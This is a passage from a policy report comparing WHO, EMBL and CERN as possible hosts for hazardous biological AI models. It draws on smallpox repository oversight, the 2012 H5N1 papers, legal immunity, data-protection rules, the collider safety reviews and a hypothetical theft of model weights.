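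A proposal can fail at the subcommittee, the Secretariat or the Assembly, and the Assembly can forbid a whole class of experiments. The advantage is that governments that had no part in the research could stop experts from approving something that frightened them, a power that CERN's or EMBL's Council could offer only to its own members. The drawback is that the ban covers useful engineering as well as reckless engineering, and the marker gene might have sped up drug tests.

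WHO cannot enforce its refusals of smallpox experiments. Its restrictions on smallpox DNA are recommendations, which it wants each country to write into its own biosafety guidelines or laws. If CDC or VECTOR went ahead with an experiment that WHO had refused, WHO could protest and tell the Assembly, but only the American or Russian government could stop the work. Neither government seems to have openly defied a refusal. The arrangement has lasted for decades with the consent of both governments, and it has given them the international permission they wanted to keep the virus.

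### Inspecting the repositories

The 2007 resolution also requires WHO to inspect both sites every two years and to publish the reports after removing sensitive details. WHO (2018) describes a typical visit, a five-day inspection of CDC in May 2017. The inspectors spent one full day in the high-containment facility, and CDC let two of them into the long-term store. They examined logbooks and the inventory, and watched archived video of staff moving material. Two people from VECTOR came as observers, so that each repository could see that WHO treated the other the same way.

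CDC had shut the laboratory for maintenance, so the inspectors could enter areas that they could not normally reach, but they saw nobody doing practical work. They asked for the procedure for fumigating rooms in the isolation hospital but did not receive it. Trainers were not consistently signing training records, but the inspectors found nothing that needed immediate correction. They asked CDC for an action plan within 30 days. WHO published the report 11 months later.

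The inspectors concluded that CDC met international standards, but added that their report "places no responsibility on the WHO". CDC remained responsible for the virus, and WHO's disclaimer would cover even a leak whose cause the inspection had missed. For smallpox, WHO does two of a host's five tasks, setting the rules and deciding on access. The repositories keep the material, run the facilities and answer for failures.

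WHO has not always kept to the two-year schedule. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* shows three intervals of about three years at CDC since 2009. The longest gap was at VECTOR, which inspectors visited in February 2019 and not again until October 2023. WHO postponed visits because of the COVID-19 pandemic and planned to go to VECTOR in December 2021 (WHO, 2022), but its list shows no inspection then. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 may have added to the delay.

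An explosion and fire damaged part of VECTOR in September 2019. Russian authorities reported that the room where the explosion occurred contained no dangerous biological material. No WHO inspection team visited for the next four years.

The record since then is better. WHO inspected VECTOR again in November 2025 and CDC from 27 April to 1 May 2026. WHO (2026) found no problem at CDC that needed immediate correction and again asked for an action plan. The CDC inspection went ahead even though the United States considered that it had left WHO in January. Inspections of smallpox virus have continued through a war and a disputed withdrawal, which suggests that both governments value them, although either could still stop allowing them.

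### Thirty years of postponement

WHO's members originally meant the smallpox repositories to be temporary. In 1996 the World Health Assembly set a date for destroying the virus, but it has put off doing so ever since.

| Year | What the Assembly decided |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Destroy the stocks in June 1999, if a later Assembly confirms the date |
| 1999 | Keep them for research until 2002 at the latest |
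| 2002 | Keep them for longer, with research limited in time and periodically reviewed |
| 2005 | Do not destroy them yet |
| 2007 | Keep them, with regular inspections and no genetic engineering |
| 2011 | Discuss the matter again in three years |
| 2016 | Discuss it again in 2019 |
| 2024 | Keep them, with a review in 2029 or sooner |

In a survey before the 1999 decision, 74 of the 79 countries that replied to WHO favoured destroying the smallpox virus stocks, one opposed it and four were undecided. WHO's committee on the question was more divided, with five members wanting to destroy the stocks by June 1999 and others wanting to wait. The Assembly then authorized keeping the stocks until 2002, and WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001) records that it asked for a new group of experts to establish what research was still necessary. When the research programme was not going to finish on time,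 the Assembly's members dropped the deadline, as the resolution in WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) shows.

The same disagreement returned in 2011. Russia and the United States wanted to wait five years before discussing a date for destroying the smallpox samples, while many countries wanted them destroyed as soon as possible. After two days of argument, the Assembly agreed to wait three years, according to Medical Xpress' *WHO puts back decision on smallpox virus samples* (2011).

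Possession of the stocks probably mattered more than votes in the Assembly. The Assembly could have passed a resolution for destruction over the two countries' objections, but it could not have made them comply, and their defiance would have damaged WHO and perhaps ended the inspections. Whoever physically held a hazardous model would have the same advantage if members voted to delete it. The 1999 decision also shows that an expiry date has limits, because members can keep renewing a temporary permission for thirty years. Having access lapse unless members renew it is still a better default than CERN's automatic renewal.

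There was also a serious scientific case for keeping the virus. American regulators approved tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox, in July 2018. When mpox, a related disease, spread to more than 100 countries from 2022, several governments used medicines and vaccines developed for smallpox. WHO cited that outbreak as evidence that the research had benefited public health, but conceded that countries had not had fair access to the products.

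It is harder to establish how much of this progress needed live virus. In 2018 most members of the advisory committee thought that vaccine developers needed no live virus beyond the studies already approved. They were divided on diagnostic tests, but most thought that work on antiviral drugs still required it. By October 2023 the committee had concluded that live virus was still essential for the research it recommended. It cited falling immunity, new mpox strains, resistance to tecovirimat in a few patients, and the possibility of somebody rebuilding smallpox virus in a laboratory. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* describes the advice to keep the virus as a consensus.

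Campaigners think the committee keeps finding reasons to continue research with live virus. The People's Health Movement complained that the committee had let American researchers use live virus to develop more diagnostic tests after concluding that good tests already existed. The complaint has some merit, since people who have spent their careers on smallpox are unlikely to declare their work finished. But the mpox outbreak was new evidence, and the committee was right to consider it.

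### Stray vials and synthetic virus

WHO's oversight of smallpox virus is based on the assumption that the two repositories hold all of it. In June 2014 staff at an American government facility found 16 old vials, some labelled as smallpox virus. CDC found live virus in six of them, including a strain that scientists had not known about. The vials had been outside the system for decades, undetected by inspections of the official stores. CDC later destroyed them in front of WHO witnesses. WHO handled the discovery well, but it had depended on the United States to find and report the vials.

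Stray copies of a model's weights would be far harder to find than a vial in a freezer.

The second threat to WHO's control is that scientists no longer need an original sample to make the virus. Researchers told the advisory committee in 2016 that they had built horsepox, a close relative of smallpox virus, from synthetic DNA. That year the Assembly recognized that people could make smallpox virus itself from published information and common laboratory procedures. Destroying both official stocks would therefore no longer guarantee the end of the virus.

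WHO responded by tightening its recommendations on smallpox DNA, but national governments and the companies that sell DNA are responsible for enforcing them. Guarding the stored virus well reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because people over whom WHO has no authority could still rebuild the virus. Guarding an AI model has the same limit if outsiders can rebuild it.

### The bird flu papers of 2012

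Smallpox gave WHO a physical substance to regulate. In 2012 it had to consider whether scientists should publish dangerous knowledge.

Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study human flu. H5N1 had killed more than half of people with confirmed infections but hardly ever passed from person to person. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

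In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the United States government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. American officials said they would work on a way to give the full details to people with a legitimate need for them.

WHO invited 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012, including both lead researchers, their funders, representatives of the journals and of influenza laboratories that work with WHO, and officials from countries that had supplied the viruses. The group preferred full publication, but only after a delay to allow time to explain the work to an alarmed public and review the safety of the laboratories. It also supported extending a pause in the research that the scientists had announced in January.

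The two bodies disagreed about who needed the details and whether anyone could control access to them. The Geneva group thought health laboratories in affected countries could use the list of mutations to watch for dangerous changes in local viruses. It also saw no practical way to get the missing details to the right people soon enough. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, which country's law applied, and how to stop recipients from passing the information on.

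The American board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions of the papers. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's in full and voted 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. It is hard to tell how much the Geneva meeting influenced the board, because the board also had clearer manuscripts and a new American policy on dual-use research to consider.

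WHO had no power to stop either paper. The Dutch government could have blocked Fouchier's by refusing the export licence it required before he sent his revised manuscript abroad, but it granted the licence in April. WHO brought in countries where H5N1 was killing people and which had no say in the American process. But its meeting was never likely to recommend suppressing the papers, because it included the researchers, their funders and the journals, while biosecurity specialists had a smaller part.

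This episode is the closest WHO has come to deciding on managed access, and the group in Geneva rejected it as impractical. A hazardous model is easier to control than a paper, because a host can let scientists use the model without giving them a copy, whereas they have to read a paper to use its methods. The difficulties over law and eligibility would still apply to a model, and WHO did not later build a system for sharing restricted research.

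### The 2022 guidance and biological AI

WHO's broadest statement on dangerous research is its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), which covers laboratory accidents, theft or deliberate misuse of material, and dual-use research. It offers common principles to governments, research institutions, funders, publishers and companies. It also sets out possible measures, from training and codes of conduct to national laws, and each country chooses those that suit it.

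WHO's guidance framework is useful to countries that have no policy on dual-use research. A health ministry can adapt it instead of hiring specialists to write one from scratch, and WHO can discuss it with every government at once. But the framework contains no licensing system and no procedure for deciding disputed cases. WHO later appointed a technical advisory group on dual-use research to help put the guidance into practice. Like the smallpox committee, the group advises WHO, but it has no similar research programme whose experiments it approves.

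The framework predates the recent debate about models such as Evo 2. WHO has since said a good deal about AI, mainly about its use in health care. Its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which handle text, images and other kinds of data, covers topics such as diagnosis, medical training and patient privacy. WHO does not appear to have published criteria for identifying hazardous biological models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or conditions for access to such models.

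WHO's work is much less detailed than the proposals by Bloomfield and colleagues or Carter and Butchello. Its advisory group could adapt those proposals, and a health ministry in West Africa would give more weight to WHO's endorsement than to a report from Washington. The group would need AI specialists to do this properly, and it would be starting late.

### The BioHub and the pandemic agreement

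WHO tried a different division of roles in 2021, when it launched the BioHub System with Switzerland. Countries can voluntarily send samples of new pathogens to Spiez Laboratory, which belongs to the Swiss defence ministry. The laboratory stores and analyses the samples, grows more material and ships it to qualified laboratories elsewhere. WHO sets the terms through standard contracts with the countries that provide samples and the laboratories that receive them. The pilot began with variants of the COVID-19 virus. WHO doesn't need its own secure laboratory because Switzerland supplies the building and trained staff. A hazardous model would need a stricter version, since the BioHub sends material out and the recipient keeps it.

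Governments are negotiating something similar on a larger scale in the pandemic agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. The annex would set the terms on which countries share samples and genetic sequences, and what they receive in return, such as vaccines. The Assembly adopted the agreement in May 2025. Shot@Life (2025), a vaccination campaign, reported that no American delegation was present. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, which rich and developing countries have disputed. The Assembly had not adopted it by the end of its May 2026 session, and WHO (2026) scheduled further talks for 6 to 17 July.

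The annex would matter to an institution hosting hazardous models because developers train these models on the same kind of sequences. Countries that supplied the data might reasonably ask for access to the models.

### What a health agency could offer

WHO's strongest claim to host the models is its contact with governments during outbreaks. The International Health Regulations require each member state to report serious outbreaks quickly and to keep an office that WHO can reach at any hour. If the virologist in Dakar applied for emergency access, WHO could confirm with Senegal's health ministry that the outbreak was real and that her institute was responsible for responding to it. Neither EMBL nor CERN has such contacts. WHO could also use these offices to warn governments if a user leaked something dangerous.

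WHO has a better record with hazardous material than its critics sometimes acknowledge. It has kept the United States and Russia, despite their rivalry, in one oversight system for smallpox virus, published inspection reports on their laboratories, and changed course when members objected to risky experiments. No other international body has done this for a dangerous pathogen.

WHO does more than advise on smallpox research, since it decides on individual experiments, but its decisions work because the United States and Russia accept them. Developers of hazardous models would have less reason to accept them. The two governments wanted recognition for smallpox stocks that most countries wanted to destroy, whereas a university gains nothing from WHO's approval unless a government or funder demands it.

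Relying on other institutions has both helped and limited WHO. It needed a maximum-containment laboratory for smallpox and used two that already existed, which was cheaper and probably safer than building its own. But when inspections lapsed in Russia, WHO could not move the stock there to another site, because moving smallpox virus requires the holder's agreement. Model weights are easier to move, so WHO could insist on a second approved site from the start, although the original operator might keep a copy.

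Hosting would also require secure computing, and there is no sign that WHO runs it for outside researchers. Its nearest equivalent is the pandemic intelligence hub it opened in Berlin in 2021, which supports a system that scans public sources for early signs of outbreaks. Analysts in health ministries use the system, but scientists do not bring their own code to the hub to run on closed data. WHO relies on partners to manage some sensitive data. For example, a foundation in Uppsala, Sweden, has managed WHO's database of reported side effects of medicines since 1978.

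## Legal immunity and outside checks on safety decisions

States usually grant international organizations immunity from national courts and some national laws. An organization that hosted a hazardous model could therefore turn away national inspectors, much as the American and Russian governments could refuse to admit WHO's smallpox inspectors. Immunity protects a host from political pressure but also makes its safety decisions harder for outsiders to check.

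### Why states grant immunity

States grant international organizations immunity so that the host country cannot control them. If British ministers could send the police to search EMBL-EBI after a decision they disliked, the United Kingdom would have far more power over the institute than its one vote in EMBL's Council gives it. The ban on taking instructions from governments would also have little effect if a government could prosecute staff who refused. Article XI of the EMBL Agreement therefore requires a headquarters agreement granting the privileges and immunities "necessary" for EMBL's work. EMBL now has such agreements with all five countries where it has sites.

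CERN's *Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities* (2004), which Cyprus ratified in July 2026, shows how extensive the immunity granted by states can be. Government officials may not enter CERN's buildings without the Director-General's consent, although they can presume it in a fire or other disaster if there is no time to ask. CERN's archives are inviolable wherever they are and whoever holds them, and governments cannot seize its property. National courts cannot hear claims about its official activities unless the Council waives immunity, apart from a few exceptions such as motor accidents. Somebody injured by one of CERN's accelerators would therefore need a waiver before suing.

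The Protocol also limits this protection. Staff have immunity only for acts within their duties, and the Director-General must waive it when it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm CERN's independence. CERN must co-operate with national authorities on public health, safety at work and the environment, and offer a fair and binding way to settle claims for damage. States keep the right to take precautionary measures for their own security. However, CERN is the first to judge whether it has met its obligations, and a government that disagrees has to go to arbitration.

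EMBL's legal protection varies by site. Its agreement with Italy, *The European Molecular Biology Laboratory Programme in Monterotondo* (2022), requires officials to get the Director-General's consent before entering the site near Rome. They can presume consent in emergencies, or when they are prosecuting a crime that did not arise from EMBL's official activities. EMBL-EBI's buildings in England have less protection. The British minister Baroness Chalker told the House of Lords that the institute's "premises do not enjoy inviolability", though it would have some immunity from seizure of its property and its staff would be immune for their official acts (Hansard, 1994).

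EMBL may take a broader view of its legal protections than the minister did. Undated contract terms for suppliers, apparently written by EMBL for its English site, refer to "the inviolability of our premises and archives". The minister's statement is the better guide to what Parliament approved, but it would be bad to discover the disagreement during a police investigation.

### EMBL's dispute with Germany

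Immunity usually covers an organization's official activities, and EMBL and Germany once disagreed about what those were. A specially formed tribunal ruled on their dispute, which concerned taxes and customs duties, on 29 June 1990. According to the case report, *European Molecular Biology Laboratory Arbitration* (1997), the tribunal had to consider whether official activities include only those directly connected to EMBL's specific purposes or everything that tends to promote them. It also considered whether general international law or EMBL's own agreements limited its immunity, and whether the Director-General had the privileges of a diplomat.

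The first question would matter a great deal to a host. Basic research would count as an official activity on either reading, but on the narrow one, the applied public-health work that fits EMBL's mandate poorly might not, so doubts about the mandate would also put EMBL's immunity in doubt. The problem would be worse at CERN, because its Protocol defines official activities by reference to Article II of the Convention, which leaves no obvious room for biological models. A biological service there might have no protection from national courts. Some people would welcome that, but the other member states would then have little defence if the host country used its courts to interfere.

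Germany and EMBL settled their tax dispute through arbitration, where they had equal standing and neither could impose its own reading. Arbitration between a state and an organization is a fair way to settle a tax bill, but it gives no role to the people whom a leak would endanger.

### How EMBL regulates its own data protection

EMBL's handling of personal data is the best available example of how it might regulate biosecurity. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) controls how organizations use information about identifiable people, and national regulators can investigate and fine them. EMBL holds a lot of this information, including genetic data, but does not consider itself subject to national data protection law.

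Instead it applies EMBL's *Internal Policy No. 68 on General Data Protection* (2018), which the Director-General issued a week before the GDPR took effect and revised in February 2025. The policy follows the main European principles and requires EMBL to have a specific and lawful purpose for using personal data, collect no more than it needs and keep the data secure. A data protection officer monitors compliance, and a three-member Data Protection Committee supervises the policy.

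A patient who believed that EMBL had misused her genetic data would complain in stages:

1. She writes to the data protection officer, who has 45 days to respond.
2. If the answer is unsatisfactory, or none arrives within three months, she can go to the committee. It has two months to decide, and can take longer over a complicated case.
3. If she still disagrees, she can ask for arbitration in Heidelberg before a single lawyer with expertise in data protection. The arbitrator's decision is final.

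The arbitrator applies EMBL's policy, its founding documents and international law, so the patient cannot rely directly on the GDPR. But both the committee and the arbitrator can award her compensation. This gives outsiders a real remedy, which matters legally as well as morally. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that German courts could refuse to hear two workers' claims against the European Space Agency, partly because the workers had other reasonable ways to pursue them.

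Two of the committee's three members must come from outside EMBL, and appointments last at least three years. Members can read any file in which EMBL processes personal data, start their own investigations and order the people responsible to stop. Neither the members nor the data protection officer may take instructions from anyone.

However, the Director-General appoints the officer and all three committee members, and receives their reports. The policy does not require the committee to report to the member states or to publish anything. In its public explanation of the policy, EMBL "deems" its rules adequate by the GDPR's standard, although the GDPR leaves that decision to the European Commission. EMBL has discussed the matter with the Commission. In the meantime, it invites European partners to send it data under an exception for important reasons of public interest.

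### Whether the same design would do for biosecurity

Some of this design would transfer well. A biosecurity committee at EMBL could have an outside majority, the right to read every log and the power to shut down a workspace, which is more than most universities have. But the system relies on complaints, so its weaknesses would matter more than they do for personal data. Patients know that their data exist and have a reason to find out what happened to them. If an access committee were too generous with a hazardous model, the people at risk would not know about the decision, and nobody in particular would have a reason to complain. Almost all complaints would come from scientists whom the host had refused, which would push the host towards leniency.

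The policy also lets EMBL set aside any requirement that would make a scientific project impossible or seriously impair it, provided that EMBL protects the data in other ways, such as encryption. The person responsible must assess the risks and send the assessment to the committee for review. This is a sensible compromise for a study of cancer genes, because donors lose some privacy but can still gain from the research. A biosecurity rule with the same exception could be set aside whenever it seriously obstructed a scientist's project, which is when the rule would be needed.

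EMBL's rules on data breaches have a similar gap. Staff must report a breach to the data protection officer immediately, and the committee is told about serious cases. EMBL may also have to tell the people affected. But the policy does not require EMBL to notify any outside authority, whereas an organization under the GDPR normally has 72 hours to inform its regulator. If someone stole a hazardous model, health ministries and police forces in many countries would need to know within hours, and they could not rely on the host alone to judge how serious the theft was.

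The policy's defence of immunity would also work badly for biosecurity. Its preface describes EMBL's inviolable archives and immunity from jurisdiction as well suited to protecting individuals from interference in matters of national security and law enforcement. That may reassure a donor who doesn't want the police to search her genome, but if model weights were stolen, the police and security services would be among the people most likely to limit the harm.

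The largest difference between data protection and the safety of hazardous models is outside pressure. EMBL wrote its data protection policy so that collaborators covered by the GDPR could keep sending it data, and they might stop if its rules became much weaker than the GDPR. No comparable law exists for hazardous models, so EMBL would have no outside standard to match, and its partners would have no legal reason to insist on one. EMBL's agreement with Italy suggests a partial remedy. EMBL can write its own research guidelines there, but they should not be less strict than Italy's. A similar clause in the British agreement would help once the United Kingdom had rules on hazardous models.

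It would be better for member states, or a body outside EMBL, to appoint the biosecurity committee and receive its reports. The committee would inspect without waiting for complaints, and the host would have to report any theft to named authorities by a fixed deadline. EMBL's Council could probably arrange most of this without giving up immunity. The host's own members could still weaken the system later.

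### Promoting a science and judging its dangers

Even a well-designed internal committee would belong to an organization with an interest in what it decides. A body that exists to promote a science may judge its dangers leniently, even if its staff are honest. They chose the field because they think it is valuable, and their reputations, funding and often friendships depend on its success. They would also bear all the harm from an unnecessary restriction, while a disaster would mostly harm other people.

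The pressure on EMBL would come mainly from its commitment to open science and its habit of measuring success by user numbers. A secure service that turned away most applicants would look like a failure in an annual report. EMBL also works closely with developers such as Google DeepMind, and its staff might hesitate to tell a partner that its newest model was too dangerous to release.

The argument shows a risk of bias, but not that any particular decision was biased. One way to test it is to look at how CERN judged whether its own work could cause a catastrophe. It did so before switching on the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring in which particles collide at very high energies.

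### CERN's reviews of the collider

Some people feared that the collisions would create something that could destroy the Earth. They worried about microscopic black holes, which might grow by absorbing matter, and strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might turn ordinary matter into more strangelets.

CERN asked six physicists, most of whom worked outside CERN, to examine these possibilities. In their 2003 report, Jean-Paul Blaizot, John Iliopoulos and their colleagues found "no basis for any conceivable threat". A second group updated the work in 2008, a few months before the collider started, and reached the same conclusion. Four of its five members, John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano and Urs Wiedemann, worked at CERN, and the fifth, Igor Tkachev, worked at the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow. Five members of CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, including the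 Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, then reviewed the second report, and the full committee endorsed it.

The central argument is easy to follow. Cosmic rays (particles from space) have been striking the Earth and other bodies for billions of years, and some of these collisions have higher energies than the collider can reach. If they produced anything that could destroy a planet, the Earth would not be here.

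Critics found a gap in the cosmic-ray argument. Anything a cosmic ray creates would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, whereas something created in the collider could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap. Mangano and the American physicist Steven Giddings answered in a separate 2008 paper that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast products of cosmic rays. Astronomers observe very old stars of these types, so dangerous black holes cannot be forming and consuming them quickly.

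CERN's safety reviews were not very independent. Most members of the second group were CERN employees, and one of them, Mangano, was assessing an argument he had helped develop. The reviewers worked elsewhere but sat on CERN's advisory committee and came from the same field. CERN had spent billions by 2008, so a finding of danger would have been extremely costly. The 2003 group was somewhat more independent, so it is odd that CERN relied more on its own staff the second time.

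Yet the physics was good. Both reports and the paper by Giddings and Mangano were public, so any physicist could look for mistakes, including some who would have become famous for finding one. The collider's safe operation since then is limited evidence that the review was careful, because a careless review of a safe machine would have had the same outcome.

Publication did most to make up for CERN's conflict of interest, but the host of a hazardous model could not rely on it as much. If a host concluded that a model was safe enough to give to a hundred laboratories, the evidence would include tests of what the model could do with dangerous sequences, and publishing those results in full might help an attacker. Outsiders would have to trust a summary, or the host would have to show the details to a few reviewers it had not chosen itself.

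### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford, criticized this kind of risk assessment in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They did not claim that the collider was dangerous. Their objection was that a report which gives a tiny probability of disaster has really given the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The argument might be flawed, and the full probability has to include that possibility:

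P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose, using invented figures, that an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one argument of this quality in a thousand contains a serious flaw. If this one does, suppose the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster follows is then one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure. Making the argument's calculation more precise would hardly change the total chance of disaster, but finding another argument that did not share its assumptions could change it a lot.

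Experts sometimes make serious mistakes. In 1954 American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that they expected to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The fallout injured Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The physicists had every reason to get the calculation right, so the mistake is hard to blame on self-interest.

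The critique only partly supports independent review, because a reviewer from the same field may share the mistaken assumption and so add little. It is also hard to apply. Nobody knows how to estimate the chance of disaster if an argument fails, so a critic could choose a number large enough to condemn almost any experiment. The critique is mainly useful for directing effort toward checking assumptions and looking for separate lines of evidence.

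The critique applies more strongly to hazardous models than to the collider. Cosmic rays gave physicists a natural experiment that had run for billions of years, but a host has no equivalent for a model that designs new proteins. It would rely on laboratory tests and on computer benchmarks that are still immature, so the chance that its assessment is wrong must be far higher than one in a thousand.

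### Why the lawsuits failed

Several people asked courts to stop the collider. Since CERN has immunity in Europe, they mostly had to aim at governments instead.

In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the United States Department of Energy and other bodies, including CERN, in a federal court in Hawaii. They argued that American agencies had helped to pay for the Large Hadron Collider and so had to complete an environmental assessment. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case that September because the United States had supplied a small part of the money and did not control the project. Its role was therefore not a "major federal action", for which the law requires an assessment. She accepted that the debate concerned people other than physicists. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 because the alleged injury was speculative, and the American government had not caused it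 and could not prevent it.

The European Court of Human Rights refused a request for an emergency order in August 2008, within days of receiving it. In Germany, a woman asked the courts to make her government use its position at CERN to stop the experiments. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected her complaint in 2010 because she had not given a coherent account of how the damage would happen, and general distrust of established physics was not enough.

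These outcomes were probably right, given how weak the evidence of danger was. But no court heard expert witnesses test the safety reports. The American courts dismissed the case because the government's role was limited and the plaintiffs lacked standing, and the German court required a plausible case before it would look further. The courts seldom gave CERN's immunity as their reason, but it helps explain why the plaintiffs sued governments that did not run the machine.

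Someone suing over a hazardous model at EMBL-EBI would face the same obstacles. EMBL could claim immunity, a court might find that the British government did not control the service, and the plaintiff would need evidence that only the host had. Lawsuits are therefore a poor substitute for inspection, which member states would have to arrange in advance.

### Splitting promotion from control

The United States separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both encouraged the new industry and licensed its reactors. Critics came to think it neglected safety, and public hearings in the early 1970s revealed that some of its own specialists doubted the emergency cooling systems it had accepted. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and a separate agency,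 later absorbed by the Department of Energy, took over research and development.

The split did not immediately produce a strict regulator. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived. Many of the old agency's staff had moved to the new one. This suggests that a new biosecurity body staffed entirely by the host's former employees would keep the host's habits.

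The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, still directs it both to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to apply safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. The two roles can help each other, because many countries accept inspectors in part to get access to technology and training.

The combination has not prevented failures. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s without discovering its secret weapons programme, which came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. They missed it mainly because they were checking material that Iraq had declared and had little right to look elsewhere, so the failure was due more to weak powers than to conflicting aims. The IAEA then asked states for wider access, and many agreed.

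The IAEA is an encouraging precedent for a host that offers a service and enforces conditions. An important difference is that IAEA inspectors mainly check what governments do with nuclear material, whereas EMBL-EBI would assess the safety of a service it runs itself. That is closer to the position of the old Atomic Energy Commission.

### What only specialists can judge

Defenders of review by scientists reply that outsiders lack the expertise to do the work. A lawyer or a diplomat could not have found the gap in the cosmic-ray argument or filled it with a calculation about neutron stars. Assessing hazardous biological models is just as technical. Judging whether a predicted mutation would help a virus spread takes a virologist, and few virologists have the right experience. An outside panel without such people could ban harmless work and miss a real danger.

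This is a good reason to have specialists on the panel, but the host does not have to employ or choose them. Another organization could have appointed physicists to review the collider. Finding independent specialists is easier in some ways in biology, because epidemiologists, vaccine developers, security researchers and public-health laboratories all have relevant knowledge and do not share one employer or one view of the risks.

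Specialists can estimate how much a model would help an attacker and how many months it would save a vaccine team. But they have no special authority to decide how much danger to accept for those months, because that is a question about values.

Outside reviewers would be most useful if they could do things a host's own committee might avoid, such as choosing which models to examine, repeating a sample of the tests with their own staff, and publishing disagreements, at least in summary. A host that knew reviewers could do this would probably take more care with its own assessments.

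Outside review adds a security risk, because each reviewer who sees detailed results could leak them or be recruited by a hostile state. The host could reduce this risk by having reviewers work inside the trusted research environment under the same rules as users. This would be slower, so during an outbreak the host might need to make a temporary decision first and have it reviewed afterwards.

### Weights stolen near Cambridge

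A hypothetical theft shows what immunity would mean in practice. EMBL-EBI's English site hosts a hazardous model that a university in another country deposited. On Monday morning the security team finds that someone used a system administrator's account on Friday night to copy the weights to a computer abroad. The administrator denies involvement. A private contractor maintains the servers.

EMBL would investigate first because its staff hold the logs. British police could also open an investigation, and since the buildings are not inviolable, they could enter under the ordinary rules. However, EMBL's British immunities protect its archive, and its property has some protection from seizure. If the archive includes electronic records, which EMBL would probably argue, officers inside the building might still need EMBL's consent to copy a server lawfully. EMBL would have strong reasons to consent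 quickly, but it might hesitate to hand over logs that contained other users' confidential research, and in a theft of this kind a day's delay could be serious.

The contractor could add to the delay. Terms apparently written by EMBL would require a supplier that received a government request for EMBL's information to notify EMBL and, where the law allowed, contest the request. Those terms are a starting point for negotiation and make sense for patients' data, but for a hazardous model EMBL would need an exception that let the contractor help the police immediately.

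Prosecution would depend on who had done what:

- An outside hacker would have no immunity. British prosecutors could charge unauthorized access to a computer, but they would need another country's help to arrest somebody abroad.
- If the administrator had stolen the weights, immunity should not protect him, because theft is not an official act. A dispute over that point could still slow the case, and the Director-General could end it by waiving immunity.
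- If he had only been careless, for example by sharing his password with a colleague to finish urgent work, his mistake might well count as an official act. Prosecutors would then need a waiver even if they had found an offence.
- The contractor's employees would be subject to British law like anyone else.

No British inspector would have a clear right to check EMBL-EBI's service before or after a theft of model weights. Inspectors visit laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, but those visits don't extend to computer files such as the weights. The data protection committee could investigate if the thief had also taken personal data, such as the names of approved users, but it would have no responsibility for the model itself. Unless EMBL had agreed to outside inspection when it took the model, only the people responsible for the failed security could explain how the theft happened.

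Compensation would be hardest to get for the people with most to lose. The university that deposited the model could claim under its contract with EMBL, probably through arbitration. EMBL could then claim from the contractor, since its standard contract terms require suppliers to insure themselves and cover losses from security breaches, though EMBL makes no similar promise to suppliers. The terms also bar both sides from seeking an urgent court order and send them to an arbitrator instead, which would be a mistake if the contractor still had a copy of the weights.

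If someone later used the stolen model to start an outbreak, a victim's family in Nigeria, for example, would have no such contract. EMBL could claim immunity in an English court. Suing its member states would probably fail too, because the House of Lords ruled in 1989 that creditors of the insolvent International Tin Council could not recover its debts from its member states. The family would also have to prove that the stolen model had made the outbreak possible, which laboratory tests might not be able to show.

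EMBL's agreement with Italy requires EMBL to carry enough insurance to cover its liabilities under the agreement. It also lets the Italian government recover from EMBL if another state brings a claim against Italy over EMBL's activities. No ordinary policy would cover a pandemic, so insurance would help only with smaller losses. Before the service opened, member states would have to promise to cover larger ones.

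### The same theft at WHO

WHO would be no easier to investigate. Its Constitution grants it the privileges and immunities necessary for its functions, in terms very similar to EMBL's. A 1947 convention on United Nations agencies and WHO's agreement with Switzerland set out the details. If the server were at WHO's headquarters in Geneva, Swiss police could not enter without the Director-General's consent, so they would initially have less access than British police would at EMBL-EBI.

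| | EMBL-EBI in England | WHO headquarters in Geneva |
|---|---|---|
| Police entry | Under ordinary British rules | Only with the Director-General's consent |
| Logs and files | Archive protected; consent probably needed | Archive protected; consent needed |
| Outside thief | No immunity | No immunity |
| Careless employee | Immune for official acts unless EMBL waives it | Immune for official acts unless WHO waives it |
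| Routine outside inspection | Only if agreed in advance | Only if agreed in advance |
| Claims by victims | EMBL can plead immunity | WHO can plead immunity |

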